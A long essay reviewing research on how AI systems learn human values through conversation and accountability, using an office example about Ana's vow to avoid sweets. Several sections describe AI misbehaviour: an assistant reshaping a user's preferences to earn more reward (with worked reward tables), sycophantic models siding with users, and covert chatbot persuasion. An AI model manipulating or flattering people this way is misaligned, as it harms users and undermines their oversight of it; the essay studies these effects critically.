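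The paragraphs went wrong partly because people don't always know their own rules. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or ".co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A friend would have pointed out the conflict and asked which answer to go by. GPT-4 was set up only to ask informative questions, so even the people who talked to it had nobody to point out such conflicts. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that calculates which question should be most informative and leaves the wording to a language model. It did better than earlier methods in tests with users, but it too was designed to gather information rather than to argue.

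### From slogans to criteria

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present the system that asks most persistently for reasons. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria that people use in choosing, and that matter to them beyond the choice at hand. Someone looking for a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend needs one that is open and would like one where they can talk intimately, but only the second criterion is a value.

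A participant first sees a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. GPT-4 asks the participant what the chatbot should take into account. People often begin with a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 then asks what good the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit until satisfied. Ana's card might mention how she feels an hour after eating, and whether she is hungry or only keeping others company.

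GPT-4 then writes stories in which a character moves from the value on one card to the value on another, and participants vote on whether the character has become wiser. If most of them think so, an arrow goes from the first value to the second. Klingefjord and his co-authors call the network a moral graph. They rank its values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, which scores a value highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If some people judge *A* wiser than *B*, and others judge *D* wiser than *A*, the votes for *A* also raise *D*'s score.

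They tried this with 500 Americans and three contentious questions. A typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. There was some evidence that the method could pick out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. They most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose towards the top of the PageRank list as more votes came in but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is one value in one scenario, so it shows only that the method can work this way.

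Participants in the trial chose cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are vague enough to suit almost any situation. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they did not test whether a card predicts what its owner will do. Edelman and colleagues have since made the moral graph a leading example of what they call thick models of value, which represent values together with the reasons and practices behind them. They describe this whole approach as "still mostly theoretical".

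### Feeling understood

The strongest result for the moral graph is that people liked it. In the trial, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly. They rated it higher than similar groups rated Pol.is, a platform on which people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Their approval matters if a machine's values need public support, but people may be happy with a description of themselves that doesn't match how they choose.

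In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) show that people can feel understood by an AI without recognising themselves in its account of their values. Twenty young adults chatted over several weeks with Day, a chatbot that presented itself as a friend. A language model then used each person's messages to predict their answers to a standard questionnaire about values. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet in a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers to the one based on the model's predictions.

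The inferred charts agreed moderately with the questionnaires, but they overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. The study can't show whether the charts or the questionnaires are a better guide to behaviour, since both describe how people see themselves. When the model answered questions on participants' behalf, they most readily accepted answers that expressed an opinion as strongly as they held it. Yun and colleagues warn that a chatbot with other aims could exploit people's impression that it understands them.

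### An hour of conversation and 25 dilemmas

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) did test predictions, with a discouraging result. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked for stories from ten areas of their lives, then followed up on unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged answers by quoting the person's own words. Of the systems described here, this interviewer was most clearly designed to return to what people had said earlier, as a friend might. Afterwards the participants responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide something fairly or which of two obligations to honour, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

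| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

GPT-5 therefore got about ten of the 25 dilemmas right whether or not it had read the interview. With only 46 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points, which is less than one extra dilemma per person.

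To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the transcripts. For 85 per cent of the wrong predictions, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the other options. In a separate check, it looked for relevant evidence without knowing anyone's answers. It found some in about half of the cases, but this evidence favoured the person's actual choice only 35 per cent of the time. In the same cases, the most common answer matched their choice 48 per cent of the time. People had talked about their fears, loyalties and ways of coping, which were somewhat relevant to the dilemmas but didn't determine what they would choose. A second model largely agreed with these findings, though no human checked either model's judgements.

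Adding the follow-up questions did raise the model's success at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33 to 54 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how a person decides. For example, someone who knows that Ana is conscientious and hates to disappoint people still can't be sure whether she will refuse a cake her manager baked.

Adapting the follow-up questions to each person made no clear difference for the 26 participants who also answered four fixed ones (40.2 against 39.4 per cent), although this adaptability should have been a conversation's advantage over a questionnaire. Su and colleagues report the same finding in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), where models of consumers built from adaptive interviews predicted their ratings no better than models built from fixed questionnaires.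 In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), choosing each question based on earlier answers worked best when there were few questions, but fixed sets could do better when there were more.

Longer interviews have had more success, though at predicting survey answers rather than choices in dilemmas. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of people from two-hour spoken interviews with an AI. Because nobody answers every question the same way twice, they had the same people repeat the surveys two weeks later. The simulations matched people's survey answers at a large fraction of the rate at which people matched their own. Su and colleagues didn't adjust for this inconsistency, so their 40 per cent may look worse than it is, but that wouldn't explain why reading the interview made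 no difference. A more likely reason for the contrast is that surveys ask mainly about attitudes, which people describe readily in an interview, while a dilemma makes them choose between things they care about.

The subject of the conversation probably matters more than its length. Five minutes of conversation about stealing bread helped GPT-4 predict people's views on stealing bread, but an hour-long interview about people's lives didn't help GPT-5 predict their choices in dilemmas the interviewer had never mentioned. If so, the machine in Ana's office would learn more from one question about honey than from a long talk about her childhood. Su and colleagues recommend asking about situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. Their four fixed questions came closer to this by asking about things like a forced compromise, but they didn't improve the predictions either.

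### What does "respectful" mean?

A system whose conversations stick to the kind of case it will have to judge has had more success. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 students to teach a machine what they meant by respectful behaviour. The setting was a small grid of orchards, each owned by a different character, where the characters could pick apples and collect rubbish.

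Each student watched a few clips of one character and explained why its behaviour was or wasn't respectful. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which considerations the student was using and suggested others. The student could accept or reject these, and go through the clips again after a change of mind. The system next looked for a clip that it was unsure how to classify. It measured its uncertainty about a clip *τ* as

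*U*(*τ*) = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The model's uncertainty about a clip was 0.9 if it gave the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if it gave them 0.95 and 0.05. It showed the student the clip with the highest uncertainty and asked for an explanation. From then on, the model classified new clips using the whole conversation, which therefore served as a personal reward function.

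The students disagreed about respect. One cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven considerations, and only one pair of students used exactly the same set. After the conversation, they all labelled 50 more clips. The full system, which used four clips per student, averaged 68 per cent accuracy on clips it had not seen, on a measure that corrects for one label being more common. A version with the explanations but without the reflective dialogue reached 59 per cent, as did small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each student.

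In a second study, nine people considered which pedestrians or passengers a self-driving car should spare. The dialogue again raised accuracy, from 53 to 65 per cent, though with so few people the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. This time ordinary training on 30 labels did better, reaching up to 79 per cent. So the dialogue was most useful where people differed widely and the model had few examples from each person. GPT-3.5 is also very weak by current standards, and a stronger model might need less dialogue or use it better.

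### Finding a value or making one

In interviews after the conversation, several students said that the system's suggestions had made them revise their definition of respect or consider new factors. They had labelled the test clips after the dialogue, so the labels reflected any new definition. The version without the dialogue had to predict those labels without access to the exchange that might have changed them. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore come from the system having influenced the people whose labels it was predicting.

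It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only a third of the students went back through the clips after a change of mind, and only one of the nine people in the second study did. Blair and colleagues believe that reflection also helps people express views they already hold. To separate the two effects, researchers could have some participants label the clips before the conversation. They could also build two versions of the system, one that kept suggesting property rights and one that kept suggesting rubbish. If each version predicted its own users well, but the two groups ended up with different definitions of respect, the accuracy would be little evidence of what anyone had meant at the start.

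Klingefjord's team faces the same difficulty. GPT-4 wrote the stories that participants voted on, and the researchers designed them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. The team acknowledges that a convincing story might sway people. Edelman and colleagues similarly worry that if a user merely goes along with a suggestion, systems that represent values as plain text may treat it as proof of what the user values. This worry seems to apply to values cards too, since GPT-4 drafts them and a participant in a hurry may approve a draft that is only roughly right.

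Li and colleagues looked for such influence and found that people who had talked to GPT-4 answered the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. But they compared the proportion of each group that said yes, so they would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Two later papers, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), report that conversations with chatbots shift people's values.

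If the constitutive claim is right, influence is not always a flaw. If a friend's question leads Ana to make up her mind about honey, the decision is still her own, but it wouldn't be if he kept proposing answers until she agreed with one. A test of how well a learner predicts her later answers can't distinguish these cases, because in both she ends up with a stable view that the learner knows about.

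### Objecting to what the machine has concluded

Several of these systems prompt people for reasons but give them less opportunity to object. Participants could edit a values card, and Blair's students could reject the criteria the model inferred, but these corrections came before the learner had acted on what it had learned. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier and longer account of Blair's system, notes that the researchers never trained an agent on the reward models, so no student could watch an agent pick apples by the new definition and object that they had meant something else.

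People who use chatbots in everyday life often notice a problem only when they see the result. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who used chatbots in their work to keep a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation. In workshops of about three hours, the participants worked out which of their values had been at stake and designed ways to respond. They described chatbots that had done something unexpected, failed at the task, or behaved in a way they found socially wrong, and seldom described the problem as a breach of an ethical principle.

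Their designs included sliders and maps for understanding and adjusting what the chatbot did. These are only proposals, since Arzberger and colleagues did not build a learner or test whether one could predict anybody's choices. The participants also proposed deliberately ceasing to engage with the chatbot, a response that none of the tested systems was designed to interpret. If the machine in Ana's office asked her about honey and she didn't reply, it would have to account for the possibility that she had no opinion or that she thought it shouldn't have asked.

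## What do accountability and mutual influence add, and what do they put at risk?

### What a broken promise teaches

Ana may not answer when the machine asks whether honey counts as a sweet, but she will probably complain if it breaks a promise to her. Suppose it has promised to keep sweets out of the office kitchen, and a colleague leaves a jar of honey by the kettle. The machine has never heard anyone call honey a sweet, so it leaves the jar. If Ana complains, the machine learns that honey counts. It learns less if she says nothing, because she may not have noticed the jar.

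A complaint can also concern something the machine would never have thought to ask about. On Friday it finds someone else's birthday cake in the fridge and throws it away, and Ana is appalled. She wanted the biscuit tin gone because she eats from it when she's bored, and she never meant to stop other people from having birthday cake. The machine did exactly what it had promised, but it learns the purpose of that promise only from her complaint.

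Ana's response to an excuse also gives evidence of what the machine promised. If it says its camera was blocked when the honey arrived, she may accept this, which suggests she expected it only to do its best. Or she may reply that it should have asked somebody else to check the kitchen, in which case it had promised more than it realised. Ana can object to a promise, unlike an entry in the silent bookkeeper's private books.

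An overhearer could learn some of this by listening to Ana reproach a colleague who had made the same promise. But if no other machine works in the office, the overhearer couldn't learn what she expects of a machine this way.

### Engaging with someone and managing them

How much the machine learns this way depends on whether people bother to complain to it. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) describes two attitudes that people take towards one another. In the participant attitude, they respond to others' goodwill or ill will with gratitude, resentment, hurt feelings or forgiveness. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. In the objective attitude, people see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. If you see a person wholly in this way, Strawson says, "though you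 may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and you can only pretend to reason with him.

The two attitudes go with different kinds of plea. "He didn't realise" excuses a single act and leaves the person answerable for everything else he does. "He's only a child" at least partly exempts him from resentment. If Ana thinks the machine didn't realise that honey was a sweet, she can tell it so and expect better. If she thinks of it as a faulty appliance, she will unplug it or file a fault report, which may mention the honey in the kitchen but is unlikely to explain why she minded.

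Strawson calls most of what he says commonplace, and he does not measure how often people give reasons to anyone. Parents explain things to small children whom they don't yet hold fully responsible, because they expect the explanation to help. So people might correct a machine without resenting it, as long as they see its behavior change when they give it a reason. Researchers could test this by telling only half of an assistant's users that it will remember their objections, then counting how many reasons each group gives.

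The machine also has an attitude towards Ana, at least in how it treats her. It can manage her, by predicting her responses and choosing whatever words or fruit bowl will produce the result it is aiming for, or it can tell her its view and let her answer. Strawson observes that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, for instance as a refuge from the strains of involvement, but they cannot keep it up for long, whereas a machine would have no difficulty doing so.

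### Should machines help to enforce norms?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that machines acting in human society should follow its norms and help enforce them. They argue that norms last because ordinary people penalise the same conduct, often only by criticising it or refusing to do business with the offender. If machines took over much of the buying and hiring and never penalised anyone, people would have less reason to follow the norms.

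Their main example is a machine that chooses suppliers for a large shop. They think it should avoid firms that flout the law but not pressure its trading partners over their politics. Many cases are harder. If a supplier's salesperson insults a racial group in an email, some communities would want the machine to drop the supplier, and others would consider the remark irrelevant to a commercial decision. The essay therefore proposes that communities democratically set up new institutions that machines could consult. One such institution might refer a difficult case to a human jury, or predict what a jury would decide.

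The proposal separates normative competence from normative compliance. A machine is competent if, across a range of communities, it does nearly as well as one that knew their norms from the start. It can't always do equally well, because learning some rules requires breaking them and being punished. Compliance depends on how many more punishable acts the machine commits, counting those nobody catches, than it would if it followed the community's norms. A colleague who knows the office norms but finishes the milk when nobody will find out is competent but not compliant.

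Enforcing norms would give a value learner more evidence. If it reproached Ana for eating a slice at a birthday party, her friends would tell it about the birthday rule, or tell it not to interfere. But enforcement can also create a rule that nobody had. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers ended up with useless norms even without reproaches, and reproaches would presumably have made this worse. So, at least while the machine is still learning, the case for complying with norms is stronger than the case for enforcing them, and it can ask whether something is a rule before holding anyone to it.

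### What answerability requires

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible under it. It isn't necessary, because people can hold someone responsible for breaking a norm. It isn't sufficient, because the conduct also has to come from the agent in the right way. For example, a machine deserves no credit for an office kitchen being free of sweets if no nearby shop sells them and the kitchen would have stayed that way whatever the machine did.

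He thinks an agent needs to be committed to the norm. He takes his account of commitment from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, and it is close to McGeer's. A committed agent who falls short of the norm is prepared to accept criticism and to try to do better.

Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to find such a commitment by looking inside an AI system, so he proposes a behavioural test. A system passes for a given aim if, when its internal limits change, it adapts its methods to keep pursuing that aim as well as it can. For example, a machine that lost half its memory might start writing its promises down. The more severe the limits a system can adapt to, the stronger its commitment. The test may be too easy to pass, because a chess program that adjusted well to having less memory would seem committed to winning, yet nobody reproaches it for losing.

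A value learner may not need to meet such a demanding standard. To benefit from complaints, it has to remember what it agreed to do, recognise when someone is holding it to that, give an honest account of what happened, and change. Whether it is truly responsible is a separate question. But it matters whether anyone can penalise the machine, or the company behind it, for a broken promise, because Pettit's account of pledges implies that Ana has little reason to rely on a machine that has nothing to lose.

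Dorsch (2025), in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, warns against going much further. He considers a social robot that people shape as they shape one another, until it can regulate itself by norms and understand its own mind. Such a robot might meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood, and people would then have to look after its welfare. Dorsch fears this would divert care that people already owe to human beings, animals and the environment, and that trying to cultivate responsibility in machines could destabilise moral practices.

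His warning applies most directly to a machine that knows itself. A learner that only keeps track of its promises and accepts correction might never know itself. But people can't easily tell the two apart, and the better the machine in Ana's kitchen apologises, the more her colleagues may feel they owe it.

### When changing Ana scores better than helping her

The assistance games described earlier treat what a person wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, *θ* stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how she evaluates what the machine does. It can change from one step to the next, and the machine's action is one of the things that change it. A natural way to score the machine is to add up her evaluations as she makes them:

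*U* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *θ*ₜ)

At step *t*, *s*ₜ is the state of the world, *a*ₜ is the machine's action, and *θ*ₜ is her state of mind. The machine can raise this score by doing what she wants or by changing *θ* so that she becomes easier to please.

One of their examples resembles Ana's case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It therefore helps her stop worrying, and she ends up content.

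The same thing can happen to Ana, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each day, the machine can keep cake away from her, reassure her that sugar is harmless and serve her a slice, or do nothing. She starts out committed to her vow, and one day of reassurance makes her carefree from the next day on. The committed Ana and the carefree Ana would rate a day of each treatment as follows.

| What the machine does that day | Ana committed to her vow | Carefree Ana |
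|---|---|---|
| Keeps cake away | 2 | −2 |
| Reassures her and serves cake | −5 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the machine keeps cake away for 30 days, she gives it a reward of 2 each day, for a total of 60. If it reassures her every day, she gives it −5 on the first day and 4 on each of the other 29, for a total of 111. Changing her mind earns the machine more than serving her wishes if it plans at least five days ahead.

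Scoring the machine by a different Ana's ratings changes the result, but not always for the better.

| Whose ratings count | Keep cake away for 30 days | Reassure her for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is each day | 60 | 111 |
| Ana as she was at the start | 60 | −150 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 60 | 120 |

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems resemble rows of this table. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks count people's reactions as they happen. Chatbots that learn from people's judgements of finished answers are closer to the last row. That row gives a machine the most freedom to influence people, because people judge everything that led up to a change in them after they have been changed.

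Counting only the ratings Ana gave at the start can keep her from changing. If the machine had learned her values in her carefree days, it would treat a later vow as a problem and try to talk her out of it. Retraining it periodically wouldn't necessarily help, because an Ana it had already influenced would sincerely tell it that she was happy as she was. Relying on the initial ratings can even favour changing someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his initial ambition would therefore change him into someone who wished it hadn't helped.

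Making the machine plan only a short way ahead removes its incentive to influence people for a later reward, but not its incentive to use clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and does its damage later.

The most cautious of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare would allow only plans that every possible version of Ana rates at least as highly as having no machine. Carefree Ana objects to the machine keeping cake away, committed Ana objects to the reassurance, and no mixture of the two satisfies both, so the machine may end up doing nothing. They acknowledge that this standard can be impractically strict, and find that each of the others either can permit influence that people wouldn't want or is also too cautious.

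The model gives the machine complete information about how each version of Ana would rate everything and how the machine's actions would change her. Somebody still has to decide which version's ratings should count, and neither watching Ana nor talking to her would settle that, because no evidence is missing.

### How easily do machines change people's minds?

In the example, Ana was assumed to become carefree after one day. With real people, influence depends a lot on whether the subject comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 users of a chatbot service they had built to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.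 The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open argument moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no change, and the open argument would shift it by 21 points. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40 per cent of its users never saw it mention a basic income. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. These conversations shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three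 weeks later.

These results are reassuring about covert propaganda, but less so about value learners. Economics comes up with a chatbot only when someone mentions it, whereas helping Ana with her vow gives a machine occasion to discuss the vow every week. She is more like the people who had a whole conversation about economics. However, Velez and colleagues measured the larger effect right after that conversation, so it may have faded.

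Moral views can shift too. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one chatbot the principle that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences, and another the principle of maximising everybody's well-being. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Afterwards, the group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot was 0.90 standard deviations more inclined to follow moral rules than the other group, and 0.98 less inclined to maximise well-being. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the two chatbots shifted views in different directions, these gaps overstate either chatbot's effect. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their answers.

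The effects in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* were smaller when compared with a control. The study's 53 participants rated the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly, then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot shifted ratings by 0.18 standard deviations more than the neutral one at first, and by 0.41 more two weeks later. It argued for leniency when people had been strict and for strictness when they had been lenient. Some of the shift could have happened without persuasion, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also infer that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion, because participants found both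 chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice an argument and still like it.

### Learning one's own flattery

A machine can also change people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

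In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment had no comparison group without a model, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise.

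This would distort a value learner's evidence. Suppose Ana quarrels with the friend who reproached her about the slice, and tells the machine about it. If it says that she was right and he was rude, she will be less likely to apologise, and may never hear his side. An earlier version of the research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the flattering model mentioned the other person significantly less often. The next day the machine asks Ana whether she minds being held to her vow. She says she does, and the machine records this opinion, which it helped to produce, as one of her values. If its designers train it on users' ratings, her approval will also make it more likely to side with users again.

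Flattery therefore undermines the accountability that made participation worthwhile. Ana's answer to the friend's reproach could have shown whether she still stood by her vow, but the machine took her side and made her less likely to answer him.

### But people change one another too

One reply is that people influence one another all the time, and that mindshaping makes them intelligible. When Ana's friends tease her about the cake, they hope to change how she behaves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that schools and public-health campaigns deliberately change what people want, and that even asking a question can change it. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. A learner that must never influence people could hardly ask them anything.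 Kanwal and Tran also object that the cautious standard Carroll and colleagues propose would usually recommend inaction, and they want designers to govern influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

They are right that a ban on influence would be hopeless, but the machine differs from Ana's friends in important ways. Her friends disagree with one another, so their influence partly cancels out. A single machine that talks to everyone in the office may push them all in the same direction, and so may its copies in other offices. Her friends also face consequences for their influence. If one of them talks Ana out of her vow and she regrets it, she can blame him, and he may be more careful next time. Accountability therefore limits influence as well as providing evidence, and a machine that changes people without answering to them lacks that limit.

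### How to tell good influence from bad

One reasonable test is openness, meaning that Ana should know she is talking to a machine and what it is trying to achieve. But openness doesn't make influence weak. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to its effect. The chatbot studied by Velez and colleagues had far more influence when it argued openly. Openness does give Ana a chance to object or end the conversation. It helps less with flattery, because a machine that agrees with people out of habit may have no plan to disclose.

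Another test is whether Ana would endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this among several limits on what a machine may do. They write *τ* for the whole course of events and *θ*_T for the person's preferences at the end, and require that

*D*(*τ*; *θ*_T) ≤ *ε*

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back and *ε* is a small tolerance. By itself, this has the same weakness as counting only the final ratings, since the carefree Ana is delighted with what the machine has done to her. They rely on their other limits, including one against manipulation, to rule such cases out. Asking the earlier Ana for permission wouldn't settle the matter either, because people sometimes learn things they didn't want to hear and are right to change their minds.

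It would be better to test the reasons than the result, by asking whether Ana would still accept the machine's reasons if she knew why it had chosen them and had heard the best case on the other side. She might if it had told her, truthfully, that a slice a week would do her little harm, but probably not if it had only praised her for being so relaxed. This test can work even if the constitutive claim is true, because it doesn't require Ana to have had a settled view before the conversation.

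In practice it can be hard to tell whether people acted because of the reasons they were given. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after talking to a persuasive AI than after a neutral conversation. The versions of the conversation that people said taught them the most also changed their attitudes the most, but did not produce more signatures. So the information that people could cite afterwards may not be what made them sign.

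Another test is whether Ana and the machine can influence each other. If Ana gives a good reason why her vow matters, the machine should drop its reassurances. A machine that argues with her but could never change its position is only pretending to reason with her, in Strawson's sense. But mutual influence isn't enough, because a flatterer changes its position whenever she pushes. The machine must respond to good reasons and resist bad ones. Designers could test this by giving it both good and bad objections, but deciding which are good requires another normative assumption.

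### Would it be safer just to watch?

A learner that only watches Ana is less likely to persuade her of anything while it learns. But a value learner eventually has to act, and its actions can change her even if the two never talk. Recommender systems mostly observe what people click on, and Carroll and colleagues use them as a leading example of systems with an incentive to change what people want. If a learner wrongly inferred that Ana valued cake more than her health, it might serve her cake every day until she came to value it more.

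Observation reduces the danger that a machine will shape the views it is trying to learn. If it hasn't spoken to Ana, it cannot have suggested to her what to say, so a record from before it arrived is useful evidence of what she thought without it. That record becomes less useful as she changes for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a visit to the doctor or a new friend.

Watching can be more useful as a check on a machine that takes part. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how people would have changed if the machine had done nothing, and talking with Ana can't reveal how she would have changed. Velez and colleagues could measure their chatbot's influence because some people used a version that didn't argue. The makers of an office machine could introduce it in only some offices, then compare what people in both groups tell somebody other than the machine about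 their resolutions. If people who worked with the machine gave up their resolutions more often, its makers would have to ask why, even if everyone was happy with it.
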